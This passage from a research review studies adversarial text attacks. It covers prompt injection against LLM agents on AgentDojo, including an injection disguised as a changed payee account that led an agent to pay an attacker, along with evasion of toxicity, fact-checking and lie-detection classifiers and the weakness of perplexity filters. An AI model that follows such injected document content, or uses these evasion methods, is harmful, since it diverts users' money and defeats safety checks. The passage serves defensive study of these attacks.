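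The main experiments used 57 user tasks from AgentDojo, set in a bank, a workplace chat and a travel service. Combining them with the attackers' goals gave 389 cases. The table shows the success rates against GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard deletes suspicious sentences, DataFilter uses a language model to remove injected instructions, and Progent restricts the agent's actions.

| Defence | Static attack | Best of four earlier adaptive attacks | AutoDojo |
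|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 23.1% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 18.1% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 5.7% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 5.1% | 7.7% |

PIGuard scored perfectly against the static attack, but it can miss attacks with new wording. In one case, a user asked the agent to pay a bill. The static injection was a command to send money, and PIGuard deleted nearly all of it. AutoDojo's version looked like part of the bill, with a small fee and a notice that the payee's account had changed. It contained no obvious command, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

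AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard averaged 28.0% but varied widely between settings. It succeeded in 56.3% of banking cases, 15.2% of chat cases and 8.6% of travel cases. Banking documents are full of accounts and amounts, which may make it easier to disguise a payment instruction as data.

The four earlier attacks were TopicAttack, AgentVigil, RLHammer and PISmith. AgentVigil searches through variations of injection templates, while RLHammer and PISmith train an attacker model by reinforcement learning. All four had the same number of trials as AutoDojo, which is fewer than their developers used. When Ma and colleagues gave RLHammer and PISmith their full published training, both improved against nearly every defence, but AutoDojo still did best against eight defences.

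The static attack beat all five adaptive attacks when the agent had no defence. Blunt commands work well if nothing removes them. Ma and colleagues also didn't let AutoDojo submit an existing injection as its final answer, whereas a real attacker could use whichever injection worked best.

The success rate also depends on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues reported a 97% success rate for TopicAttack against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent in their own tests, but it reached at most 23.1% on AgentDojo. Their benchmark gives the agent a prepared input, while in AgentDojo the agent has to work through the whole task.

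Repeated feedback seems to add little after the first attempts. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo's success rate was 26.0% with two rounds, 28.0% with six and 30.8% with twelve. Giving the language model the filter's scores and the reasons for each failure lowered the rate to 23.4%. Ma and colleagues explain that the model then wrote text that passed the filter but was less effective at directing the agent, the same trade-off Biswas found. They report no margins of error, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

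Newer agents were much harder to mislead. With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo succeeded 5.1% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini, 8.2% against DeepSeek-v4-Pro and 0.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The static attack failed every time against all three.

### Vague requests

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much each one leaves for the document to specify. The table shows AutoDojo's success rates against GPT-4o-mini for each kind of task.

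| What the user specifies | Example | No defence | ProtectAI | PIGuard | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action and all the details | Change my address to this one | 32.3% | 3.9% | 17.3% | 20.5% |
| The action, but not all the details | Pay the bill in this file | 60.5% | 18.5% | 31.1% | 38.2% |
| Neither | Do everything on my to-do list | 79.2% | 45.8% | 54.2% | 54.2% |

The vaguest requests are the most vulnerable to attack, probably because the agent relies on the document for instructions. An attacker can add an item to a to-do list without writing anything that looks out of place.

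The size of the effect is uncertain because the last row covers only 24 cases, based on four user tasks. Also, 91 of the 127 cases in the first row are travel tasks, which were the hardest to attack, so some of the gap may come from the difference in setting rather than the wording of the request.

A second benchmark, AgentDyn, has 114 cases of the vaguest kind and gives some support to the link between vaguer requests and more successful attacks. AutoDojo's success rate there against an undefended GPT-4o-mini rose from 26.1% for the most specific requests to 69.4% for the middle group and 81.6% for the least specific. The pattern held for coding and shopping tasks but not for everyday errands, where attacks often succeeded with every kind of request. It also appeared in GPT-5.4-mini on the original benchmark, at much lower rates of 3.9%, 8.8% and 33.3%.

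### Writing for an unknown request

AddSent starts from the exact question the model has to answer. AutoDojo's attacker knows the page and the general kind of service, but not what the user will ask. It can make a false charge look like part of a bill, but it can't tell whether the user wants to pay the bill, summarize it or check it against last month's.

This limits how well the text can suit the agent's task. When Ma and colleagues let the attacker use separate feedback for each user request, the attack's success rate against PIGuard on travel tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7%.

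## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

An attack counts as a success when the target classifier's label changes, but the new label is sometimes correct. One severely toxic comment that Sultana and colleagues attacked was a tirade of swearing at a Wikipedia editor. In the altered version, the swearing is gone and the writer tells the editor, "You are contributing to the problem, and I hope you realize that." Most readers would call this a rude complaint rather than a severely toxic comment. If the correct label has changed, a classifier that no longer labels the comment severely toxic is right, and the attack has failed.

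The attack's design makes such changes in meaning likely. In this case, the instructing model's prompt to the writing model was to keep the comment's meaning but remove any aggressive, profane or derogatory language, which is what made the comment toxic.

Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, measured how much such cases can inflate a success rate. They had GPT-4.1 and the small open model Mistral 7B rewrite 400 false claims in five different ways, and gave the results to two fact-checking models along with fixed evidence. Besides the usual success rate, they report one that counts only valid rewrites:

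VASR = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] · H(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

N is the number of claims the fact-checker originally got right. The first term is 1 if the rewrite changes the verdict and 0 otherwise. H is 1 if the rewrite still makes the original false claim and 0 otherwise.

In the worst case, counting only valid successes cut the success rate from 78.40% (294 of 375 claims) to 0.27% (one claim). This attack worked by removing or weakening facts, so the drop isn't surprising, but the ordinary success rate doesn't show it. Other rewrites corrected the claim by accident. Given the false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* dates from 2010, Mistral wrote that it came out in 2007, which is true, and added a rumour about 2005. The fact-checker changed its verdict, which the usual measure counts as a success.

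To compute H, a program splits the claim into its subject, relation, object and modifiers such as dates and quantities, then checks whether each part still follows from the rewrite. Two experts labelled 400 rewrites, and the program agreed with them on 87.5%. When it disagreed, it had usually accepted a rewrite that the experts rejected. In the experts' view, about a fifth of the rewrites it accepted had changed the claim. The published accuracy figures imply that the experts accepted only 180 of the 400.

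### Similarity scores

Most studies use cheaper checks. The commonest is cosine similarity. A sentence encoder turns the two texts into vectors u and v, and the score is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Texts on the same topic tend to have similar embeddings, even if one contradicts the other. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96. When one of the two sentences was negated, the similarity rose to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes the problem to researchers defining similarity mainly by topic, without accounting for negation.

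BERTScore, which PromptAttack's filter uses, has a similar weakness. It averages over all the words, so reversing one word has little effect on the score. Sultana and colleagues tested both BERTScore and cosine similarity on two sentences with opposite meanings. One called a project "a complete success" that beat expectations, and the other called it "a complete failure" that fell short of them. The BERTScore was 0.964 and the cosine similarity was 0.819.

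One of Sultana and colleagues' spam rewrites scored much lower, with a BERTScore of 0.829 and a cosine similarity of 0.287. The original asked the reader to call a number for a customer service announcement. The rewrite gave the same number but was about changes to monthly subscription billing. The researchers argue that the scores are misleading because the new message still serves the spammer's purpose. It does, but it tells a different story, so a low score for meaning seems fair. A message can keep its correct label while losing its original meaning, and a spammer may only care about the label.

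### What a score of 0.98 establishes

In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used similarity scores to argue that their attacks on automated peer review preserve meaning. They altered scientific papers to get better marks from four language models acting as reviewers. Depending on the attack and the model, 71% to 92% of attempts on their main dataset raised a paper's total marks by at least one point.

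They then calculated the BERTScore between each altered sentence and its original:

| Attack | Type of change | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words | 0.989 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 0.983 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 0.982 |
| PuncAttack | Punctuation | 0.975 |
| StyleAdv | Whole sentence, in biblical style | 0.856 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that most of the changes preserve the original meaning. But in one of their examples, BERT-Attack changed a sentence about a method for "implicit relation discovery" to say "explicit relation discovery", which in a technical paper is a different method.

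The sentence has 20 words. If the 19 unchanged words each score 1 and the swapped word scores 0.6, the average is 0.98. (This is simplified, because changing one word also slightly shifts the vectors of its neighbours.) A score of 0.98 therefore mostly reflects how little of the sentence the attack changed. PuncAttack's example puts a stray "&" inside "conjunction", which doesn't change the meaning, yet the punctuation attack has a lower average score than the attack that reversed the meaning of "implicit".

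Texts about different things can also get high BERTScores. When Lin and colleagues compared pairs of human-written reviews, pairs about different papers averaged 0.847 and pairs about the same paper averaged 0.840. Reviews are much longer than single sentences, so the comparison is rough, but StyleAdv's score of 0.856 is weak evidence that a sentence kept its meaning.

The study also tested whether 31 graduate students noticed the changes. When shown an original and an altered paper, they picked out BERT-Attack's version 50% of the time, no better than guessing. When they knew that a paper had been attacked, they found the altered paragraph only 8% of the time. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the swaps preserve meaning, but it could equally mean that readers don't notice when a claim has changed, since "explicit relation discovery" looks normal to anyone without the original.

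### Asking readers about word swaps

Morris and colleagues had crowd workers rate 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, with ten workers rating each example. The workers saw the original and altered texts and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack, an older synonym attack, averaged 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set as the standard for a valid example.

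One review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and BERT's label went from negative to positive. The swap arguably changed the review's meaning too, so the new label may not be a mistake.

Human ratings depend on how the question is worded. In earlier studies, people often rated how "similar" two texts were. People tend to rate texts as similar if they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ, so their ratings can be wrong in the same way as a similarity score.

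Morris and colleagues also looked for the similarity thresholds at which people agree that the meaning survives. These turned out to be 0.9 between the vectors of the two words and 0.98 between the vectors of the two passages. They reran TextFooler with both thresholds and a grammar checker:

| Texts | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
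| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The word threshold caused most of the fall in success rates. Without it, the rates on these datasets went back up to between 53% and 87%.

Some of the lost successes may have been valid. Morris and colleagues set the word threshold by asking whether one word can replace another "in general", with no sentence around it. Context-aware attacks look for swaps that work in a particular sentence, and those swaps could fail this test. The sentence threshold can also be too lenient, since the negated sentence about grants also scored 0.98, though with a different encoder.

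*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), the largest study of readers, came three years later. It surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 texts, some unaltered and some altered by nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants labelled each text positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later, they saw some altered texts beside the originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved on a scale from 1 to 4.

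| Texts | Given the correct label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

TextFooler's clumsy synonyms made people suspicious but hardly affected how they labelled the texts. Texts altered by the gap-filling attacks BAE and CLARE looked somewhat more natural, but people labelled them little better than chance. Many of BAE's and CLARE's successes must therefore be cases like "bad acting", where the classifier may have been right to change its label.

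*BERT is Robust!* (2021) reached a similar conclusion by examining individual word swaps. Crowd workers tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning, whether or not they could see the surrounding sentence. Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, also found that four widely used substitution methods produce many substitutes that are ungrammatical or change the meaning.

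Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the number of words changed and the share of texts that people labelled correctly. That undermines another common argument, that altered texts are valid because the attack changed only a few words. Their texts all came from reviews and had at most 50 words, so the results may not carry over to long documents. They also may not apply to swaps that a large language model suggests. Two judges correctly labelled 89% of LLM-Attack's texts, though that attack also had much stricter rules.

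### What language models change when they rewrite

A full rewrite can be fluent and still leave things out or make things up. Sultana and colleagues looked through their own attacks' outputs by hand and found several such problems:

- Hate speech and toxic comments had become less aggressive.
- Spam messages often had a placeholder where the suspicious link, phone number or email address had been.
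- Some of the false political claims had gained a fictional scenario, yet still got high similarity ratings.

One hateful tweet called a woman a sexist insult and rated her six out of ten. The altered version keeps the rating but replaces the insult with "this person". Another text claimed that a congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company. The altered version says he "supported" it. A politician can support a decision without being responsible for it, so the two claims need separate fact-checks.

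Sultana and colleagues suggest that the softening happens because language models are oversensitive to slang. One open-source classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.966 to a sentence telling people not to use a sexist insult. If an insult alone can trigger a filter, removing it might change the label even when the hostility remains, which would make some of the softened texts valid. The study can't show how many, because it didn't have people label the rewrites without seeing the originals. It also doesn't count how often each problem occurred, so the success rates can't be corrected.

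The researchers argue that a real spammer could put the missing links back by hand. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the messages would still get past the filter with the links restored, and a suspicious link is one of the signs of spam.

Sultana and colleagues preferred a language model's ratings to cosine similarity and BERTScore. GPT-4o seems better than those metrics at spotting opposites, since it rated the "success" and "failure" sentences 1 out of 10. The fragments that Llama-3-70B accepted from Static Deceptor suggest it was a poor judge. It gave its own rewrites of hateful tweets an average rating of 7.7, although their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.10, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o's rewrites. Cosine similarity is a crude measure, but a gap that large suggests Llama accepted texts that had little to do with the originals.

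Sultana and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as the judge, with human oversight, and expect such errors to become rarer as models improve. That improvement may also make models better at exploiting a lenient judge, because the attack rewards any text with a high enough rating.

Cen and colleagues' results also suggest that judging a rewrite as a whole is too lenient. When they removed the step that splits claims into parts, their system accepted 69.5% of the rewrites instead of 52.5%, while the experts had accepted 45%.

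### Human ratings of newer rewrites

A few recent studies have had people rate text that language models wrote or rewrote, and the results are better than for word swaps. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), four people judged 50 pairs of texts from each of two datasets. Their labeling accuracy fell from 84% on the originals to 82% on the altered texts in one dataset, and from 97% to 94% in the other. They also rated the altered texts as slightly more natural than the originals. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), human raters checked the rewrites for validity, and the researchers excluded none.

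Some studies use a less strict test. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), a study of AI-text detection, had three people rate 300 pairs and reports that at least 92% of the rewrites were fluent and "topically faithful". The "success" and "failure" sentences would pass that test because they are about the same topic.

In the most informative of these studies, *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) told a language model to polish claims from scientific papers while keeping their meaning. Four researchers in language processing judged 282 of the results and considered 81.8% consistent with the original. The figure was 90.0% when the model had only inserted one decorative word, such as "noteworthy", and 74.5% when it had rewritten the claim to be more convincing to reviewers. So a language model changes the meaning of a claim fairly often even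 when it isn't being used to attack a classifier.

The raters also disagreed about which claims had changed. A common measure of agreement is kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is how often the raters agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Here kappa was only 0.25, which sounds terrible. But if two raters each answer "same meaning" 82% of the time, they will agree on about 70% of the texts by chance alone. In that case a kappa of 0.25 means that they actually agree on about 78%. Another measure, which is less sensitive to lopsided answers, came out at 0.71.

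Some of the disagreement is easy to understand. One claim was that 46.6% of a study's participants were primary school graduates, and the cautious version changed the figure to "approximately 46.6%". Some readers will see this as a change in tone and others as a weaker claim.

### How the fact-checker attack checks meaning

Bethany and colleagues put more effort into checking meaning than most. Besides passing GPT-4o's check of the core claim, each rewrite had to reach a cosine similarity of 0.61 and a BERTScore of 0.77. (They rescaled BERTScore so that unrelated sentences score near zero, which makes 0.77 a stricter limit than it would be on the scale that Lin and colleagues seem to have used.)

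Three people judged 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims, chosen to cover the full range of both scores. Bethany and colleagues then set the two thresholds to let through the fewest rewrites that changed a claim's meaning. The judges agreed perfectly on whether the rewrites were coherent. Their agreement on whether the meaning was the same was lower, with a kappa of 0.610, which is usually considered substantial but is well short of perfect.

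The judges never saw the rewrites that eventually fooled the fact-checkers. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge this, and acknowledge that GPT-4o, which also wrote the rewrites, may be biased towards text from its own model family. They reply that the two similarity scores provide an independent check because they come from different models. They add that successful rewrites had average BERTScores of 0.84 to 0.86, well above the threshold, and that the changes were stylistic.

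The similarity scores are independent of GPT-4o and can catch a rewrite that goes off topic, but they often miss a negation or a changed date. If GPT-4o overlooks a small change that reverses a claim, the other two checks will probably overlook it too. Some of the changes also affect more than style. Successful rewrites often contained words like "might" and "reportedly", which weaken a claim and make it easier to defend.

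The attack also selects for rewrites whose change in meaning the checks missed. It keeps rewriting until a version passes every check and changes the verdict, and a fact-checker is more likely to change its verdict if the claim's meaning has changed. Suppose that 5% of the rewrites that pass the checks have a new meaning, and that the fact-checker changes its verdict on 60% of those but only 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 rewrites that pass, 30 with a new meaning and 95 with the old one would count as successes, so 24% of the successes would be invalid. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse. A low error rate on 200 calibration pairs doesn't show that few successes are invalid, because those pairs hadn't been through the same selection.

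## Are the changes tailored to each text, or the same everywhere?

A "context-aware" attack may still make the same kind of change to every text, such as making it longer and more formal. The language model fits its wording to each sentence so that the result reads well, but the attack may work just because the target handles that style badly.

An attacker can also tailor the changes to the target classifier instead of to each text. For example, if a classifier is more likely to rate a story as credible when it contains a date, the attacker can add a date to every story.

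### Fooling a lie detector

The most direct evidence comes from *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, October 2026). In this experiment, people and Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, both had to rewrite short personal stories so that a classifier would change its prediction of whether each story was true.

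The stories came from a dataset in which some people described an event from their own lives and others made up a story from a summary of someone else's event. The target was ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, which the researchers had trained to tell the true stories from the invented ones. It was right 78% of the time. The attackers worked only on stories that it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence, so that a very small change wouldn't be enough to flip the label.

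Each attacker had up to ten attempts at rewriting a story and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each one. The rewrite had to keep the meaning, sound natural and stay within 20 words of the original length. The researchers collected 330 attacks from people and 330 from the model, then dropped 37 people who had failed attention checks and 52 of the model's attacks with a version that was too short.

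Other people then rated how well each rewrite followed from a summary of the story. The model's rewrites scored about as well as the originals, but the ones people wrote scored lower, so the researchers removed the 70 with the lowest ratings. This left 501 attacks, 223 by people and 278 by Llama.

| Task | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie pass as truth | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth pass as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

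People did equally well in both directions. Llama succeeded with only 5 of the 118 true stories, despite having ten attempts and a confidence score after each.

The classifier's accuracy was about the same after both sets of attacks, at 48% for people's and 46% for Llama's. Its AUC is the probability that it rates a random true story as more truthful than a random lie, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC must have been 1 before the attacks, since the classifier had labelled all the chosen stories correctly. It fell to 0.59 after the human attacks but only to 0.77 after Llama's. Llama seems to have pushed nearly every story towards "truthful", which makes the classifier mislabel the lies but still rank many of them below the true stories.

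Pfründer and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They correctly predicted that people would be better at making truths look like lies. They also predicted that people would need fewer attempts than Llama to reach their best result, but people took 4.5 attempts on average and Llama took 3.0.

### Specific cues or a general style

The researchers measured 30 features of each story before and after the attackers changed it. Several come from reality monitoring, a theory that memories of real events contain more sensory detail and fewer signs of reasoning than invented ones. The table shows the average changes in three of the 30 features.

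| Feature | People, lie to truth | People, truth to lie | Llama, lie to truth | Llama, truth to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality-monitoring score | +0.81 | −2.96 | +2.26 | +2.57 |
| Share of words about thinking (points) | −0.91 | +1.93 | −1.36 | −2.32 |
| Reading level (school grades) | +4.03 | +1.95 | +7.13 | +8.95 |

People moved the first two features in opposite directions depending on the goal, as the theory predicts, but Llama moved them in the same direction whatever the goal.

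One participant tried to make a true story sound false by writing that a neighbour "dropped dead" instead of "passed away". Llama's changes were blander. In a story about breakfast with a niece, it wrote that the pair were "savoring the treat" and ended with a wish to "create lasting memories". A simple classifier using only the 30 features told Llama's rewrites from the originals 99% to 100% of the time, compared with 70% to 77% for the human rewrites.

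Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people used cues to lying in a targeted way, while the model made generic changes that signal truth. They suggest that training language models to be honest may leave them without a good sense of how lies sound. They also suggest that a lie detector detects signs of lying and classifies a story as true when it finds none. A thorough rewrite would remove many of those signs at once.

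A control experiment partly supports this. Llama rewrote the same stories once each, with no mention of lies or a classifier in the prompt. After these rewrites, 35.4% of the lies passed as truth, against 53.8% after Llama's first attempt in the main experiment, so about two-thirds of the first-attempt success came from ordinary paraphrasing. Almost no truths passed as lies in either case. The researchers take the 18-point difference as a sign that Llama's rewrites in the main experiment were aimed at fooling the classifier. That seems right, but Llama may have done this by applying the same style more heavily.

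The study has some important limits:

- **The analysis of cues was exploratory.** The researchers hadn't registered it in advance. People and Llama responded differently to the goal on only five of the 30 features, and the differences were small.
- **It covers one attacker model in detail.** Two other open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, showed the same asymmetry in a preliminary test. Llama lowered the classifier's confidence by 60 points on lies and 10 on truths. The figures were 46 and 10 for Gemma, and 35 and 17 for Qwen. A stronger model might do better at both.
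- **It covers one target and one task.** The classifier was right only 51% to 59% of the time on other kinds of lies, such as fake hotel reviews and false testimony in court. It may have learned quirks of one dataset instead of general signs of lying. The researchers acknowledge that people may have succeeded by hitting on those quirks.

The experiment also doesn't establish that the model makes the same changes everywhere. The averages show that Llama didn't adapt to the goal, but not whether it treated every story alike. It could have added a smell to one story and cut "I think" from another and still produced the same averages. Its rewrites are easy to spot, which shows that they share a style, but Llama may have made more individual choices within that style.

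### How people swap words

An earlier paper, *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), compared people with four automated attacks. The 43 participants changed 170 film reviews one word at a time to mislead a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. They could see how much each word affected the classifier's score, and what the new score was after every change. Other people then judged whether the changed reviews were positive or negative.

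| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| BAE, replacement only | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

(SememePSO looks for words that share the same basic units of meaning.)

About two in five of the successful human attacks changed the sentiment of the review. The figures show that human changes were valid less often than automated ones, although Pfründer and colleagues say this study found the opposite. The valid human examples read about as naturally as the automated ones.

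People needed far fewer queries than the programs, but the comparison is skewed in their favor. The count excludes the queries needed to identify which words mattered, and the researchers didn't test the programs with a limit of 11 queries.

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, compared the words that people and programs chose in the examples that kept their sentiment. The programs' replacements were typically between 4 and 12 times rarer than the original words, while the human ones were less than twice as rare. Words that carry sentiment themselves made up 21% of the human replacements, compared with 14% of TextFooler's and 4% of BAE's.

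BAE chooses each replacement word to fit the surrounding sentence, yet its replacements were about seven times rarer than the original words. An attack can therefore tailor each change to its context and still produce the same pattern across texts. BAE did not use a large language model, so attacks written by one may not show this particular pattern.

### One style for four fact-checkers

The attack on fact-checkers by Bethany and colleagues should be a good place to look for tailoring, because GPT-4o revised its instructions separately for each claim and each fact-checker. The successful rewrites nevertheless have a lot in common:

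| | Original claims | ICL | Verifact | Perplexity | ClaimBuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 103 | 159 | 155 | 148 | 132 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 64.4 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Change in sentence structure | – | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, and their reading level rose from about eighth grade to college. The syntax changed by a similar amount for every fact-checker. The rewrites also used more hedging words, such as "potentially" and "some", where the originals had plain ones like "says" and "because". ClaimBuster's rewrites changed least, perhaps because an early attempt was usually enough.

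Bethany and colleagues link each pattern to a stage of fact-checking. They think hedging, extra length and altered syntax make it harder to find evidence, and that complex sentences are harder to compare with evidence in plainer language. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. They didn't test a version of the attack that could only hedge or only add length.

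The figures also cover only the rewrites that worked. GPT-4o tends to write long, formal sentences anyway, so the failed rewrites may have had the same style. If so, the style wouldn't explain which rewrites succeeded. Measuring the failures would be an easy first check. Measuring the rewrites from the version with fixed instructions would help show whether the feedback made the style more pronounced.

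### Signs of adaptation

Some evidence, however, suggests at least some adaptation to each text. Feedback raised the success rate of Bethany and colleagues' attack, and Sultana and colleagues got more spam text messages past GPT-4o when the instructions depended on each message.

*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) tested adaptation to the target more directly, using the same collection of stories as the lie-detector experiment. GPT-4o rewrote each invented story twice. One prompt explained that human readers would take detail as a sign of truth. The other described a simple classifier that counts words and phrases, listed its ten most important ones (including "ago", "year" and "recent"), and gave its score for the story.

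| Rewrites | Classifier's accuracy | Share of lies the classifier caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 80% |
| Aimed at people | 63% | 77% |
| Aimed at the classifier | 51% | 55% |

Human readers showed the reverse pattern, telling truths from lies slightly better than chance when GPT-4o had aimed its rewrites at the classifier, but not when it had aimed them at people.

A language model can change its approach to suit a target, at least when it is told which cues the target uses. Llama had to infer these from confidence scores, and it failed to make true stories look false. But Kleinberg and colleagues' experiment doesn't show tailoring to individual texts, because GPT-4o received the same list of words for every story.

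### Tests that would separate the explanations

One way to test for tailoring is to withhold the information it requires. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for a related task, in which a small Llama model rewrites a text to hide who wrote it. In one version, the model received a profile of the author's style based on five samples. In another, it was told only to write in a neutral style, and in a third, only to paraphrase. The table shows how well a classifier could still identify the author, as an F1 score out of 100.

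| Rewriting | Blog posts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 76.8 |
| Plain paraphrase | 36.6 | 29.4 |
| Neutral style | 24.1 | 22.6 |
| Based on the author's profile | 26.0 | 20.8 |

The neutral style worked about as well as the profile. Khan and colleagues argue that the profile helps preserve the content, but the difference was small on blog posts, and the neutral versions stayed closer to the originals on reviews.

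A similar experiment on an adversarial attack could apply one text's strategy to another. Let S_plain be the success rate of a plain paraphrase, S_own the rate when the attacker uses a strategy written for the text at hand, and S_other the rate when it uses a strategy written for a different text. Then

S_own − S_plain = (S_other − S_plain) + (S_own − S_other)

The first bracket is the gain from a general style of attack, and the second is the gain from tailoring. If the second is close to zero, the attack isn't adapting to each text in any way that helps it.

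Dynamic Deceptor would be easy to test this way because it writes out its instructions before rewriting. A researcher could give the writing model the instructions for a different spam message, keeping the number of attempts and the check on meaning the same. The two messages would have to be fairly similar. Otherwise, the attack might fail only because the instructions refer to a phrase that isn't in the message being rewritten.

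A researcher could test whether document context matters by having the attacker model rewrite the same sentence with the whole document, with no other text, and with an unrelated document of the same length. Including the unrelated document would show whether any difference comes from the relevant context or just from a longer prompt. Readers would also need to judge how well the changes fit, since context might improve the fit without making the changes any more likely to flip the label.

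It would also help to know whether a claim rewritten to fool one fact-checker also fools the other three, which Bethany and colleagues didn't test. If most did, that would suggest a shared weakness to one style, while if few did, it would suggest that the feedback had led to changes that exploit something specific to each system.

These experiments would need to be fairly large. Reliably distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 40% one takes nearly 400 texts per condition if each condition uses different texts. Using the same texts in every condition would usually reduce that number.

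## Why do defences built for word swaps miss fluent rewrites?

Most defences for text classifiers date from when attacks swapped characters or words. They either look for odd wording or protect against texts that differ only slightly from the original. A language model's rewrite reads naturally and can differ greatly from the original, so it tends to escape both.

Sultana and colleagues tested three defences on texts from Deceptor, their pair of attacks in which a language model revises its failed rewrites. They generated the texts before applying the defences, so the attacks could not adapt to them. If anything, the results overstate how well the defences work.

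### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects text that is too surprising to a language model. For a text of T tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50.

Because the formula averages over the whole text, a few words of gibberish can go undetected in a long message. Suppose 95 tokens each have a probability of 1 in 50 and five neighbouring tokens each have a probability of 1 in 100,000. The perplexity of the whole text is still only 73. A windowed filter calculates the perplexity of every run of w neighbouring tokens and uses the highest result. With w = 5, that result is 100,000, which makes the gibberish easy to detect.

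These filters are suited to catching attacks like TextFooler, whose ill-fitting synonyms sharply raise a text's perplexity. Sultana and colleagues tested both kinds on Deceptor. They used Llama 2 13B to measure perplexity, chose a window of five tokens because many texts were short, and set each threshold so that at most 1% of clean texts would be flagged. The table shows the lowest and highest miss rates across five sets of texts and two target models. The last row covers the cruder attack that plants a fake answer in the text.

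| Attack | Missed by the plain filter | Missed by the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Deceptor | 91.21% to 100% | 97.80% to 100% |
| Static Deceptor | 76.78% to 100% | 98.33% to 100% |
| Planted fake answer | 66.50% to 100% | 7.00% to 100% |

The windowed filter was no better than guessing against either version of Deceptor, since a filter that flagged 1% of texts at random would miss 99% of attacks. It did worse than the plain filter, probably because ordinary messages also contain surprising runs of five tokens, such as names, slang and phone numbers. The threshold has to be very high to avoid flagging those.

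Among the Deceptor texts, the plain filter did best on Static Deceptor's spam for Llama-3-70B, possibly because many of those texts were short fragments.

A perplexity filter, which flags surprising text, would flag original political claims sooner than rewritten ones. In the attack on fact-checkers by Bethany and colleagues, successful rewrites had an average perplexity of 73 to 111, depending on the fact-checker, while the original claims averaged 207. A few very odd claims can pull an average up, but no threshold would catch the rewrites and spare the originals.

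Reversing the filter to flag text that is too predictable worked about as well as guessing in *Beyond Global Scalars*. The paper tested seven detectors based on token probabilities on text that six recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written under instructions to disguise it in 36 different ways. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.55. All seven measured probabilities with a very small Qwen model, so a larger one might give better results.

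The study's detector tracks probabilities from token to token instead of averaging them, and combines them with what a trained model learns about style. It had an AUC of 0.83 and caught 58% of the AI-written texts at a 5% false alarm rate on human ones. That is a real improvement, but the detector identifies AI-written text rather than attacks. Many honest people use a language model to polish their messages, and a filter that blocked AI-written text would block those too.

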